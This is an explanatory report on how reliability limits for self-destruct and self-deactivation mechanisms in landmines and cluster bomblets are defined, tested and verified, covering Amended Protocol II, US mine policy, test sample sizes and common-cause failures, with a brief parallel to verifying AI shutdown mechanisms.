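# Reliability Requirements for Self-Destruct and Shutdown Mechanisms, from Munitions to AI

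## What are self-destruct and self-neutralization mechanisms, and what makes up a reliability requirement?

A self-destruct mechanism automatically blows up a munition, such as a landmine, if nothing else has set it off by a certain time. A self-neutralization mechanism makes the munition inoperable without destroying it. Both are used because mines and unexploded bomblets stay dangerous long after the battle has ended. Some arms control rules therefore require weapons to disable themselves, and a few also limit how often the mechanism may fail.

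Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). About 84% of them were civilians. In Syria, where many people returned home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). These totals include weapons with and without self-destruct mechanisms, so they show the scale of the overall problem but not how often the mechanisms fail.

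The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which binds 162 countries, prohibits antipersonnel mines whether or not they destroy themselves. The United States has not joined the treaty and relies instead on mechanisms that destroy or deactivate the mines. In a review of its landmine policy, the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) argues that mines which "reliably self-destruct and self-deactivate" deal adequately with the humanitarian risk. That argument depends on the mechanisms being reliable, and the Daily Herald, reporting on the interim US policy of December 2025, noted that ordnance experts have long warned of high failure rates in such mines.

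The same question arises for AI, because operators and authorities may need to stop a running AI system and keep it stopped. If a company promises only that a shutdown will work, it has not said how often the shutdown may fail or how anyone outside the company could check.

### The treaty definitions

The standard definitions come from a treaty that restricts landmines without banning them outright, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996). The relevant terms are in Article 2:

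- A self-destruction mechanism is an automatic mechanism, either built into the munition or attached to it from outside, that "secures the destruction of the munition".
- A self-neutralization mechanism is an automatic mechanism that "renders inoperable the munition". It has to be built in.
- Self-deactivating means automatically making a munition inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion of a component" that it needs in order to work, for example a battery.

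All three are automatic. The protocol defines remote control separately, as control by commands from a distance, so a mine does not have a self-destruct mechanism just because a soldier can blow it up by radio.

Self-destruction leaves a crater and some fragments, while a neutralized or deactivated mine still holds its explosive, and people who find it later cannot tell from the outside whether its battery is flat. The US Army's field manual *FM 20-32 Mine Countermine Operations*, issued in 1998 and amended in 2001, therefore instructs soldiers to treat any mine they find after its self-destruct time as unexploded ordnance.

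### How a scatterable mine works

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), an audit by the US Congress's investigative office, divides American mines into "dumb" ones, which stay active for years unless someone disarms or detonates them, and "smart" ones, which stay active for a preset period. Most smart mines are scatterable, meaning that aircraft, artillery or ground dispensers spread them over the surface. In the Gator system, for instance, an aircraft drops a dispenser holding 72 anti-tank mines (the BLU-91/B) and 22 antipersonnel mines.

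The design is decades old but apparently still in use. Iranian state media showed munitions near the city of Shiraz, and in March 2026 the investigative group Bellingcat cited three weapons experts who thought the munitions looked like BLU-91/B mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment.

Combining the field manual with the audit gives the following life cycle:

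1. At launch the mine receives two arming signals. One is usually physical, such as spin, acceleration or the separation of stacked mines, and the other is electronic. The need for both is a safety measure. The electronic signal also starts the self-destruct clock.
2. A delay follows, two minutes in the Gator system, during which the mine comes to rest and the aircraft leaves.
3. When the delay ends, a self-test checks the circuits. About 0.5% of mines fail it and blow up at once.
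4. A mine that passes stays active until something sets it off or its time runs out. Most systems have settings of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The explosion comes at some point between 80% and 100% of the set time, so mines with a 4-hour setting start to blow up after 3 hours and 12 minutes, and mines with a 15-day setting after 12 days.
5. If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the battery should run down within 120 days. The fuze works electrically, through a magnetic sensor in the anti-tank mines and through trip wires that break a circuit in the antipersonnel mines, so without power it cannot fire.

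In this design, a mine that fails its self-test explodes within minutes, while soldiers still expect the area to be dangerous, instead of being left behind as a defective mine. The backup also requires little of the hardware, because it relies on the battery going flat rather than on a timer working.

People make some of the choices in the sequence. Factories set the timer on artillery-delivered mines, and nobody can change it afterwards. Soldiers place the Modular Pack Mine System, a mine dispenser, by hand and can restart the 4-hour timer up to three times.

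### How a bomblet works

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets that are meant to explode when they land. A self-destruct mechanism gives a bomblet a second chance to explode if its impact fuze fails. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) examines the workings of the M85, an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 290 grams. A 155-millimetre artillery shell carries 49 of them.

The shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and a small charge pushes the bomblets out of its rear while it is still spinning. The spin throws each bomblet's locking pin outwards. A folded ribbon on top of the bomblet unfurls in the air stream, and its drag turns the bomblet nose-down and unscrews a striker. With the pin and striker out of the way, a slide inside the fuze moves into the armed position. The same movement drives a firing pin into a chemical delay charge and lights it. On landing, the striker should fall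 onto the detonator and set off the bomblet. If that fails, the delay charge should fire the detonator 15 seconds after being lit, normally 5 to 7 seconds after impact.

The M85's two ways of exploding are not independent. The delay charge lights only if the slide moves, and the slide moves only if the ribbon, pin and striker have all worked. The ribbon can stay folded, get knotted, tear off or tangle with another bomblet. King and colleagues count at least 20 possible causes of failure before either route becomes available. Both routes also end at the same detonator, so neither works if the detonator is defective. The delay charge is a backup for an armed bomblet whose striker fails to set off a working detonator, for example because soft ground cushioned the landing.

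Engineers call a single fault that disables both the main mechanism and its backup a common-cause failure. Because of such faults, multiplying the two mechanisms' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often both fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the striker fails in 5% of bomblets and the delay in 2%. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of bomblets, or one in a thousand. But if a slide also jams in 1% of bomblets and disables both mechanisms, the overall failure rate is at least 1%, ten times the earlier figure, however reliable the delay charge is.

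### The seven parts of a requirement

According to the Army's field manual, 2 to 5% of US scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. The Department of Defense gave GAO a self-destruct reliability of 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000. The manual's rate is 200 to 500 times the department's, and a reader who has only the percentages cannot tell whether one of them is wrong or whether they measure different things. A complete reliability requirement removes that doubt in advance. It has seven parts:

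1. which items count
2. what calls the mechanism into action (in safety engineering, a "demand")
3. what counts as a failure
4. the time limit
5. the permitted rate of failure
6. the conditions under which the rate must hold
7. the confidence with which someone must show it

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these choices. A mine has a 48-hour self-destruct timer and a battery that should run flat within 120 days. The maker scatters 1,000 of them on a test range, and 40 never arm. Of the 960 that do, 912 self-destruct within 48 hours, 30 self-destruct a few days late, and 18 never self-destruct. The batteries in 15 of those 18 are flat by day 120, leaving three mines that still work.

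| Items counted | What counts as a failure | Time limit | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scattered | Has not blown up | 48 hours | 88 | 8.8% |
| All 1,000 scattered | Has not blown up | 120 days | 58 | 5.8% |
| The 960 that armed | Has not blown up | 48 hours | 48 | 5.0% |
| The 960 that armed | Has not blown up | 120 days | 18 | 1.9% |
| The 960 that armed | Still works as a mine | 120 days | 3 | 0.3% |

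All the rows accurately describe one trial, but the highest rate is 28 times the lowest. The 1996 protocol counts only "activated" mines in its limits, which allow at most 10% to fail to self-destruct and at most one in a thousand to still work later. On a plain reading, this would exclude the forty mines that never armed, although a clearance team would still have to find and deal with them.

People have long argued over what counts as a bomblet failure. Most references give the M85 a failure rate below 1%, but some sources quote a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which leaves out duds that had not armed. The argument for the narrower count is that if the M85's slide does not move fully across, a locking pin should catch it halfway and leave the bomblet safe. King and colleagues reject the distinction because, in the sensitivity tests they examined, forces comparable to rough handling or transport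 could arm an unarmed bomblet and then detonate it. This is a strong reason to count every dud, since a child who picks one up may handle it that roughly.

The time limit depends on whom the rule should protect. The 30 late mines make no difference to a farmer who returns after a month, but they could kill soldiers who trust the timer and cross on the third day. A mine that self-destructs far too early meets any humanitarian limit but is useless to the commander.

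It also matters what counts as a demand. Every mine that reaches its set time without being triggered tests its timer, but a bomblet's delay charge is tested only when the impact fuze has failed first. If 950 of 1,000 bomblets explode on landing, the trial includes at most 50 tests of the delay charge, not 1,000.

Even a small permitted failure rate can leave many duds. A fully loaded MLRS rocket launcher carries 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each, or 7,728 in total, so a 1% failure rate leaves about 77 on the ground.

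Operating conditions can change how hardware behaves. The US Army's technical manual *TM 9-1345-203-12* tells soldiers not to use the M86, a small antipersonnel mine, below −25°F (about −32°C). In such cold, the mine may explode within five minutes or later than its programmed time, and a test in mild weather would not reveal either fault.

For the invented mine, a complete requirement might be that, of all mines that arm, no more than one in 200 may still work as a mine 120 days after landing, once the 48-hour timer has expired. The limit would apply on hard or soft ground and at any temperature from −30°C to 50°C, and the maker would have to show at 95% confidence that the mine meets it. The maker's trial, with three failures in 960, or about one in 320, is not enough to show this. A design with a failure rate just over the limit would do this well or better in about 29% of such trials,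 and 95% confidence allows no more than 5%. The maker would have to test more mines, including some in the cold.

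## What numbers did the 1996 landmine protocol set?

The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* allows at most 10% of activated antipersonnel mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days. Both limits are in paragraph 3 of its Technical Annex. The protocol, usually called Amended Protocol II, is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. States adopted the amended text on 3 May 1996 and it took effect on 3 December 1998, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The protocol's 107 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which has joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

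The limits apply to all antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft, artillery, rockets or mortars. They also apply to mines laid by hand, unless the minefield has a marked perimeter, a fence or similar protection, and military personnel who keep civilians out. An army may use mines with no self-destruct mechanism inside such a minefield, but before leaving it must clear the area or hand it to another state's forces that agree to clear it.

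### The arithmetic

Suppose an army scatters mines and 10,000 of them activate. The protocol allows up to 1,000 to remain on the ground on day 30 and up to 10 to still function on day 120. It sets no limit between those dates on how many of the 1,000 are live, so an army could leave 1,000 working mines in a field on day 100 and still comply.

The second limit determines how good the backup has to be. If the self-destruct mechanism fails in a share *s* of the activated mines, and the backup then fails in a share *b* of those, the share still working is *s* × *b*, which may not exceed 0.001. A self-destruct mechanism at its limit has *s* = 0.1, so *b* can be at most 0.01. In other words, the batteries must have run flat in at least 990 of the 1,000 leftover mines. A better self-destruct mechanism leaves more room for the backup to fail:

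| Self-destruct failures by day 30 | Mines left out of 10,000 | Highest permitted failure rate of the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 5% | 500 | 2% |
| 2% | 200 | 5% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% |

The table assumes that no mine self-destructs between day 30 and day 120. In the last row, the backup could fail every time without exceeding the numerical limit, but each mine must still have one.

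The backup's failure rate here is its rate among mines whose self-destruct mechanism has failed, which may differ from its rate among mines in general. It can be lower if one battery powers both the timer and the fuze, because a battery that dies early prevents self-destruction but also leaves the mine unable to fire. A fault is more dangerous if it stops the timer and also makes the battery last longer, for instance because the broken timer no longer draws current. Testing batteries in working mines would not reveal this longer battery life.

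Neither limit covers the explosive left behind, so deminers could still face 1,000 mines on day 120, plus any that never activated. FCNL, a Quaker lobby group that wants the United States to ban the mines, objects to the military's term "non-persistent" for this reason. The objection is partly right. A mine with a flat battery no longer reacts to a footstep, which removes the main danger to a passer-by. But burning it or taking it apart can still set off the charge, and a farmer cannot safely plough the field until someone has cleared it.

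### Why 10% and one in 1,000?

The protocol doesn't explain either limit, but both fit the American mines of the time. The US Army's field manual gives a failure rate of 2 to 5%, and the longest timer setting was 15 days, both well within the first limit. The manual also gives 120 days for a battery to run flat, which is exactly the protocol's second deadline.

This suggests that negotiators set the limits to fit weapons that at least one major military power already had. It is not proof, because the manual came out two years after the protocol and its 120-day figure may come from there. The negotiating process also supports this reading. Every state had to agree, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), so any country that relied on mines could block a limit that its own stocks would not meet.

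### Gaps in the wording

Of the seven parts of a complete requirement, the protocol is clearest on the permitted rates and the time limits. But the time limits run from the day the mine is laid, regardless of its timer setting, so a mine set to self-destruct after 4 hours counts as a success even if it explodes on day 29.

The protocol is less clear about which items count. Article 2 defines fifteen terms, but not "activated". It is also unclear whether the percentages apply to each type of mine, each production batch or a country's whole stock. If a country has equal numbers of two types, one failing 2% of the time and the other 15%, its average failure rate is 8.5%. That is within the limit, but the second type alone is well outside it.

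What counts as a demand is similarly unclear. Suppose 10,000 mines activate, enemy troops and vehicles set off 2,000 before their timers run out, and 900 of the remaining 8,000 fail to self-destruct. That is 9% of the activated mines but 11.25% of those whose timers ran out. Only the first figure meets the protocol's 10% limit, and the protocol has no rule for choosing between them.

Only mines that can still "function as a mine" count as failures at day 120. Article 2 defines a mine as a munition designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. On a plain reading, a leftover mine that no longer reacts in this way does not count as a failure, even if it would explode in a fire. This count is narrow in the same way as the hazardous dud rate for bomblets.

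Perhaps the most important words are "designed and constructed", which apply to how a factory makes the mines and not directly to how they perform in use. If 15% of a country's mines failed in a war, that would be evidence of a bad design, but the government could reply that the design was sound and that soldiers had stored the mines too long or used them in extreme cold. The protocol specifies no temperature, soil or storage time that would settle the argument.

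This wording has the advantage that a government can check a design before it uses the weapon, when a check can still prevent harm. But the result depends heavily on the test, and the protocol sets no test method, sample size or confidence level. A government could test 20 mines, see one fail, and report a failure rate of 5% without breaking any rule on testing.

### Who checks?

No outsider checks whether mines meet these numbers. Article 13 requires the parties to hold a conference every year and to submit reports before each one. The reports may cover "any of" several matters, including the steps a country has taken to meet the technical requirements. The reporting form has a page for those steps, Form C, but no rule requires a government to include a failure rate or test data.

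The CCW Amended Protocol II Annual Conference's *Draft final document* (2025) lists reports from only 66 of the 107 parties. China, India, Russia and the United States sent reports, but Pakistan did not. Six parties sent only a summary sheet, which countries use when little has changed since the previous year. Maldives and Mauritius did not let other parties see their reports, and Cabo Verde released only the part on how it informs its soldiers and civilians about the protocol. The conference asked its experts to look for ways to raise the reporting rate.

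Article 14 requires governments to prevent and suppress violations, and to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol. Governments also undertake to consult each other about disputes, directly or through the UN Secretary-General. There are no inspections, independent tests, or bodies with the power to investigate suspected breaches.

The United States narrowed this further when it ratified the protocol in 1999, declaring that a commander's decision may be judged only on the information reasonably available at the time. Israel and South Korea made similar declarations. A commander who relied on an official failure rate could cite that rule if field evidence later showed the rate to be wrong.

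### Nine more years for old mines

Countries that could not comply at once could postpone both limits for up to nine years, but only for mines made before the protocol took effect. The treaty register for the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* shows that five did so. China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine postponed the limits for scattered and hand-laid mines, and Belarus for hand-laid mines only. During the postponement, a scattered mine needed either self-destruction or self-deactivation instead of both, and a hand-laid mine needed at least self-deactivation.

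A government that declared a deferral in effect admitted that some of its older mines missed the limits, or that it could not be sure they met them. But none of the five declarations gives a failure rate for those mines or a schedule for replacing them. The nine-year deferral period ran from the protocol's entry into force, so it ended in December 2007. Even if the period ran separately for each country, the last deferral, Russia's, would have ended in September 2014.

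Hungary declined the deferral, promised to destroy all its antipersonnel mines by the end of 2000, and said it would gather the remaining stock in one place so that international monitors could inspect it more easily. Monitors could have counted the mines there, but to measure a failure rate they would also have had to activate some and wait to see how many failed.

### Anti-vehicle mines have no numerical limit

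Article 6 requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have an effective self-destruct or self-neutralization mechanism and a backup, but only "to the extent feasible". It sets no percentage or number of days. The mine should stop working once it no longer serves its military purpose, as judged by the army that laid it. Hand-laid anti-vehicle mines do not need a self-destruct mechanism.

A single air drop can therefore contain some mines under each set of rules. The antipersonnel mines in a Gator dispenser must meet the numerical limits, but the anti-tank mines beside them do not have to. According to CBS News, Iranian state television said the munitions found near Shiraz, apparently anti-tank mines, killed several people, and state media said some exploded after being handled. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the images showed no sign that antipersonnel mines had been dropped with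 them.

Governments spent years trying to agree on stricter rules for anti-vehicle mines. By 2006 they were deadlocked over whether the mines must be detectable and how long they may stay active, according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006). Many delegations wanted binding rules on both. Others replied that such rules could weaken their national defence, and that anti-vehicle mines did too little harm for the rules to bring much humanitarian benefit. As a compromise, one delegation suggested letting each country choose whether to be bound, but some disliked having optional rules inside an optional protocol.

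The drafts kept the 1996 protocol's two failure limits but extended the time for self-destruction from 30 days to 45. At most 10% of activated mines could fail to self-destruct in that time, and at most one in 1,000 could still function after 120 days. One version required the 10% limit to hold "with a 90 percent confidence level", which would have filled a gap in the 1996 text.

Even this would have been a modest gain. The confidence level appeared only in a list of voluntary best practices, and it did not apply to the one-in-1,000 limit, which is much harder to demonstrate. A footnote left each state to assess the reliability of its own mines. The talks failed, and there is still no protocol on anti-vehicle mines.

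### The Mine Ban Treaty and the countries leaving it

The 1996 negotiators could not agree on a total ban on antipersonnel mines, so governments that wanted one negotiated it outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Its members promise never to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, however rarely the mines' self-destruct mechanisms fail, and to destroy their stocks within four years. They may keep a small number for training.

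A ban is easier to check than a failure rate. One freshly laid mine is good evidence that somebody has broken the ban, but an outsider needs many mines of the same type, and a way to test them, to show that the type exceeds a 10% failure limit. The drawback of the ban is that if a country decides it needs antipersonnel mines, even ones that self-destruct very reliably, it has to leave the treaty.

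Five countries have now left the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025. Finland followed in early 2026, and Poland's exit took effect on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during its war with Russia. The other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw during an armed conflict.

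All five departing countries are still parties to Amended Protocol II, so its limits now matter more to them. Any new antipersonnel mine they scatter has to meet both limits from the start, because countries could defer compliance only for mines made before the protocol took effect. But mines they lay by hand along a border, behind a fence and under guard, need no self-destruct mechanism.

### US policy since December 2025

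On 2 December 2025 the Department of War cancelled the Biden administration's rules on antipersonnel mines and issued an interim policy. It allows US forces to use mines anywhere in the world with the approval of the regional or functional commander. All activated mines must be "designed and constructed to self-destruct in 30 days or less" and must have a self-deactivation feature as a backup.

The department describes its standards as stricter than the protocol in some respects, and they do cover more mines. The 30-day rule and the backup also apply to anti-vehicle mines, and to hand-laid mines even inside a fenced area. But the policy itself states no permitted failure rate. This makes little difference for scattered antipersonnel mines, because the department also promises to follow the protocol, with its 10% and one-in-1,000 limits. For anti-vehicle mines, the policy sets a deadline but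 doesn't limit how many may still be active after it.

The 2025 policy tells the armed services to keep checking the reliability of the self-destruct and self-deactivation features in stored mines, but it does not require them to publish the results. The Washington Times (2020) reported that when the Pentagon issued an earlier policy with the same 30-day limit, officials put the chance that an antipersonnel mine would still be active after its set period at 6 in a million. That would be about 170 times better than the protocol requires, but the 2025 policy does not require the department to meet that figure.

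The interim policy was meant to last only until a review produced a permanent one. The review had 90 days, until 2 March 2026, to make its recommendation. The department does not appear to have published a replacement, and a guide that FCNL updated after the Shiraz reports still treats the December memo as current. The memo lists what the Secretary expects from the permanent policy, including no geographic limits on mine use and an end to the destruction of stocks that are still safe and usable, but the list does not include a maximum failure rate.

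## How many tests does it take to show a failure rate?

To show with 95% confidence that a mechanism fails no more than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. The 1996 protocol's limit of one working mine in 1,000 requires 2,995. Each failure raises the number of trials needed. The calculation depends on assumptions that often don't hold for weapons or software, and showing a very low failure rate takes an impractical number of trials.

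### Tests without a failure

If each bomblet fails with probability *p*, one bomblet works with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* bomblets all work with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, a trial of 100 bomblets has no failures about 37% of the time, so 100 bomblets without a failure is weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. With 299 bomblets, the chance of no failures drops just below 5%, so a trial of that size without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

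For any other limit, the tester sets *p* equal to the limit and finds the smallest *n* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*. This gives 300 tests for a 1% limit and 3,000 for 0.1%, close to the exact numbers.

Doctors use the same rule in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

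The protocol's one-in-1,000 limit is therefore much harder to test than its 10% limit. Twenty-nine mines that all self-destruct are enough to show that the 10% limit is met, but showing the same for the one-in-1,000 limit takes 2,995 activated mines, none of which still works after 120 days. This may be why the 2006 draft on anti-vehicle mines attached a confidence level only to the 10% limit.

### Allowing for some failures

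A large trial will usually produce some failures. If it produces *s* of them, the condition becomes

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05, summed from *k* = 0 to *k* = *s*

where:

- *n* is the number of items tested
- *s* is the number that failed
- *p* is the limit on the failure rate
- *k* takes each whole number from 0 to *s* in turn
- C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* items fail, or *n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!).

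Each term is the probability that a design with a failure rate exactly at the limit fails *k* times in *n* tests, and the sum is the probability that it fails *s* times or fewer. When *s* = 0, the sum is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

King and colleagues calculated the sample sizes for failure-rate limits from 0.06% to 3% in their study of the M85 bomblet. The 10% column below uses the same formula, and its first two values match those in *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report.

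| Failures | 0.06% limit | 0.1% limit | 0.3% limit | 1% limit | 2% limit | 3% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,992 | 2,995 | 998 | 299 | 149 | 99 | 29 |
| 1 | 7,905 | 4,742 | 1,580 | 473 | 236 | 157 | 46 |
| 2 | 10,491 | 6,294 | 2,097 | 628 | 313 | 208 | 61 |
| 3 | 12,921 | 7,752 | 2,583 | 773 | 386 | 257 | 76 |

The smallest trial is the cheapest, but it often rejects good designs. A bomblet design with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, would have at least one failure, and so be rejected, in about 26% of 299-bomblet trials. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The 95% confidence level controls only the consumer's risk.

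A good design is more likely to pass a larger trial. For a 1% limit, King and colleagues allow at most 4 failures in 1,000 bomblets, 83 in 10,000 and 948 in 100,000, so the highest observed rate that passes rises from 0.4% to 0.83% to almost 0.95%. They call 10,000 bomblets a very comprehensive test by the standards of 2007. Even a trial of that size could support the M85's claimed hazardous dud rate of 0.06% only if it produced no more than one hazardous dud.

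A common shortcut replaces the exact sum with a normal distribution, or bell curve. With no failures, the usual shortcut gives a margin of error of zero, so 20 tests without a failure would seem to prove that the product never fails. NIST, the US standards institute, recommends exact limits when failures are few.

### A worked example

The invented mine described earlier had to meet a limit of one in 200: of all mines that arm, no more than 0.5% may still work on day 120. Its first trial, with three failures in 960, was too small. Suppose the maker now plans a trial of 2,000 armed mines. A design exactly at the limit would leave 10 working mines on average, but it might do better by luck:

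| Mines still working on day 120 | Chance of this many or fewer if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 13.0% |

The maker can therefore have at most four failures. On day 120 the inspectors find five mines still working. The observed failure rate is 0.25%, half the limit, but the design fails the test. It may well meet the limit, but the trial has not shown this at the required confidence.

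Letting the maker test another 100 mines whenever a design narrowly fails would raise the risk of accepting a bad design above 5%, because the design would get a second chance. The maker might ask for this now, because five failures in 2,100 would have been a pass.

King and colleagues' procedure checks the results more than once, which raises the chance of passing a design that fails too often. For a 0.06% limit, they would stop and pass the design after 4,992 tests without a failure, but would continue to 10,491 if two bomblets failed. If a tester applied the same procedure to a 1% limit, with checks at 299, 473, 628 and 773 bomblets, a design that fails exactly 1% of the time would have about a 10.7% chance of passing at one of them, more than twice the intended 5%. To avoid this, the tester can fix the sample size and the permitted number of failures in advance, or use a stricter threshold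 at each check.

### What the formula assumes

The formula uses the same probability of failure for every item. A real stock contains items from different batches and of different ages, so the tester has to draw the sample at random from the whole stock. Even then, the result is an average, which can be low even if one group fails often. Suppose the maker tests 500 of the 2,000 mines at −30°C, and four mines fail, all in the cold. The design passes, although 0.8% of the cold mines failed. To show that the mines meet the 0.5% limit in the cold, the maker would need to test 598 of them at that temperature without a failure.

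The trials also have to be independent, meaning that one result does not make another more or less likely. Bomblets from the same shell share its spin and the height at which it opens, so a fault in either can make them all fail together. For such faults, the sample size is the number of shells. Seven M85 shells hold 343 bomblets, which would be more than enough to test for a 1% limit if their results were independent. But if 5% of shells open too low for any of their bomblets to arm, and every other bomblet works, the true failure rate is 5%, and a test of seven shells still has a 70% chance of showing no failures.

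Software failures cluster too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes the example of a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. A failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause later ones. The companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), describes independence as a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings return to the same starting state between them.

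Salako and Zhao found that when there is doubt about whether tests are independent, a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with some failures. This is probably because a tester would also see an unbroken run of successes if each test largely repeated the one before, while scattered failures are evidence that the tests differ.

Finally, the test has to resemble real use, including the conditions that trigger the mechanism. On hard ground, as in Norway's firing trials, few bomblets need their self-destruct mechanism. In the earlier example, firing 1,000 bomblets would test the delay charge at most 50 times. Even with no failures, those tests would show only that the charge fails less than about 6% of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 tests of the charge without a failure, or about 6,000 bomblets.

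### Two mechanisms and a common cause

Testing the main mechanism and the backup separately would take far fewer tests, but the results can be combined this way only if the two fail independently. The protocol's one-in-1,000 limit is the product of a 10% self-destruct failure rate and a 1% backup failure rate. Showing the first would take 29 tests without a failure, and showing the second would take 299, for a total of 328 mines instead of 2,995.

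But this works only if the two mechanisms fail independently. Suppose 0.2% of mines have a timer that burns out on landing, and a burnt-out timer draws so little current that the battery lasts beyond 120 days. If everything else works perfectly, two mines in 1,000 are still live on day 120, twice the limit. In about half of trials, none of the 328 mines would have the fault, so the design would pass. It would pass the full trial of 2,995 mines only about once in 400 times.

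The lower the target, the more damage a small common cause does. Take two mechanisms that each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail about once in a million demands. The table shows what happens if some of each mechanism's failures come from a fault that disables both:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail, per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
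| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |

If 5% of each mechanism's failures come from a shared fault, both will fail together 51 times as often as multiplying their separate failure rates suggests. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, so making the separate parts of either mechanism more reliable hardly helps. Testing each mechanism on its own also can't show how often both will fail together. Directly showing a joint failure rate no higher than one in a million would take about 3 million demands on the complete system without a joint failure.

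In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) work through a software version of this problem. They consider three programs written by different teams from the same specification. The programs vote on each output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Each program fails on one input in a million, and the system handles one input per second. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

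Giving each computer its own casing and power supply makes it plausible that physical breakdowns will be independent. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people often make mistakes on the same difficult case. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

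Independence is also very hard to confirm by testing. Suppose each program fails once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no coincident failure. Anyone who then assumed independence would calculate a failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, over 300 times too low.

### When testing alone is not enough

Aircraft control software may have to meet a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculate that a tester running a single copy of the system should expect to wait more than a million years for one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

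Fixing bugs along the way does not solve the problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyse, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as the programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each fix also creates a new version of the program, possibly with a new bug, so earlier clean tests are weaker evidence about the new version.

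Testing is more practical for a system that acts only occasionally, because a tester can run through years of demands quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that software which receives one input a month could be tested to the same target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real systems could be tested this quickly, since systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check the answers.

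The number of tests still matters if the limit is a rate per demand. At one test per minute, showing a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands takes three weeks. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a protection system that fails at most once in 10 million demands. Showing this would take 57 years at the same pace. The proposed limit for a later reactor design was one in a billion, which would take 5,700 years to show.

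Computers can run simulated tests much faster than that. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the "oracle", the person or program that decides whether each output is correct. If there is a 2% chance that the oracle cannot recognise a certain dangerous failure, that doubt remains even after billions of passed tests.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its top safety level, but warns that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

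### Proof, design and experience

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including ones nobody would think to test. But it applies to a formal description of the software, and the description may be wrong or leave out something important about the real world. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

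They argue that proof and careful development mainly support a different claim, that the software has no relevant faults. They call the chance of this the "probability of perfection". If that probability is 99%, there is a 99% chance that the software never fails and a 1% chance that it fails at some unknown rate, which is different from failing on 1% of demands.

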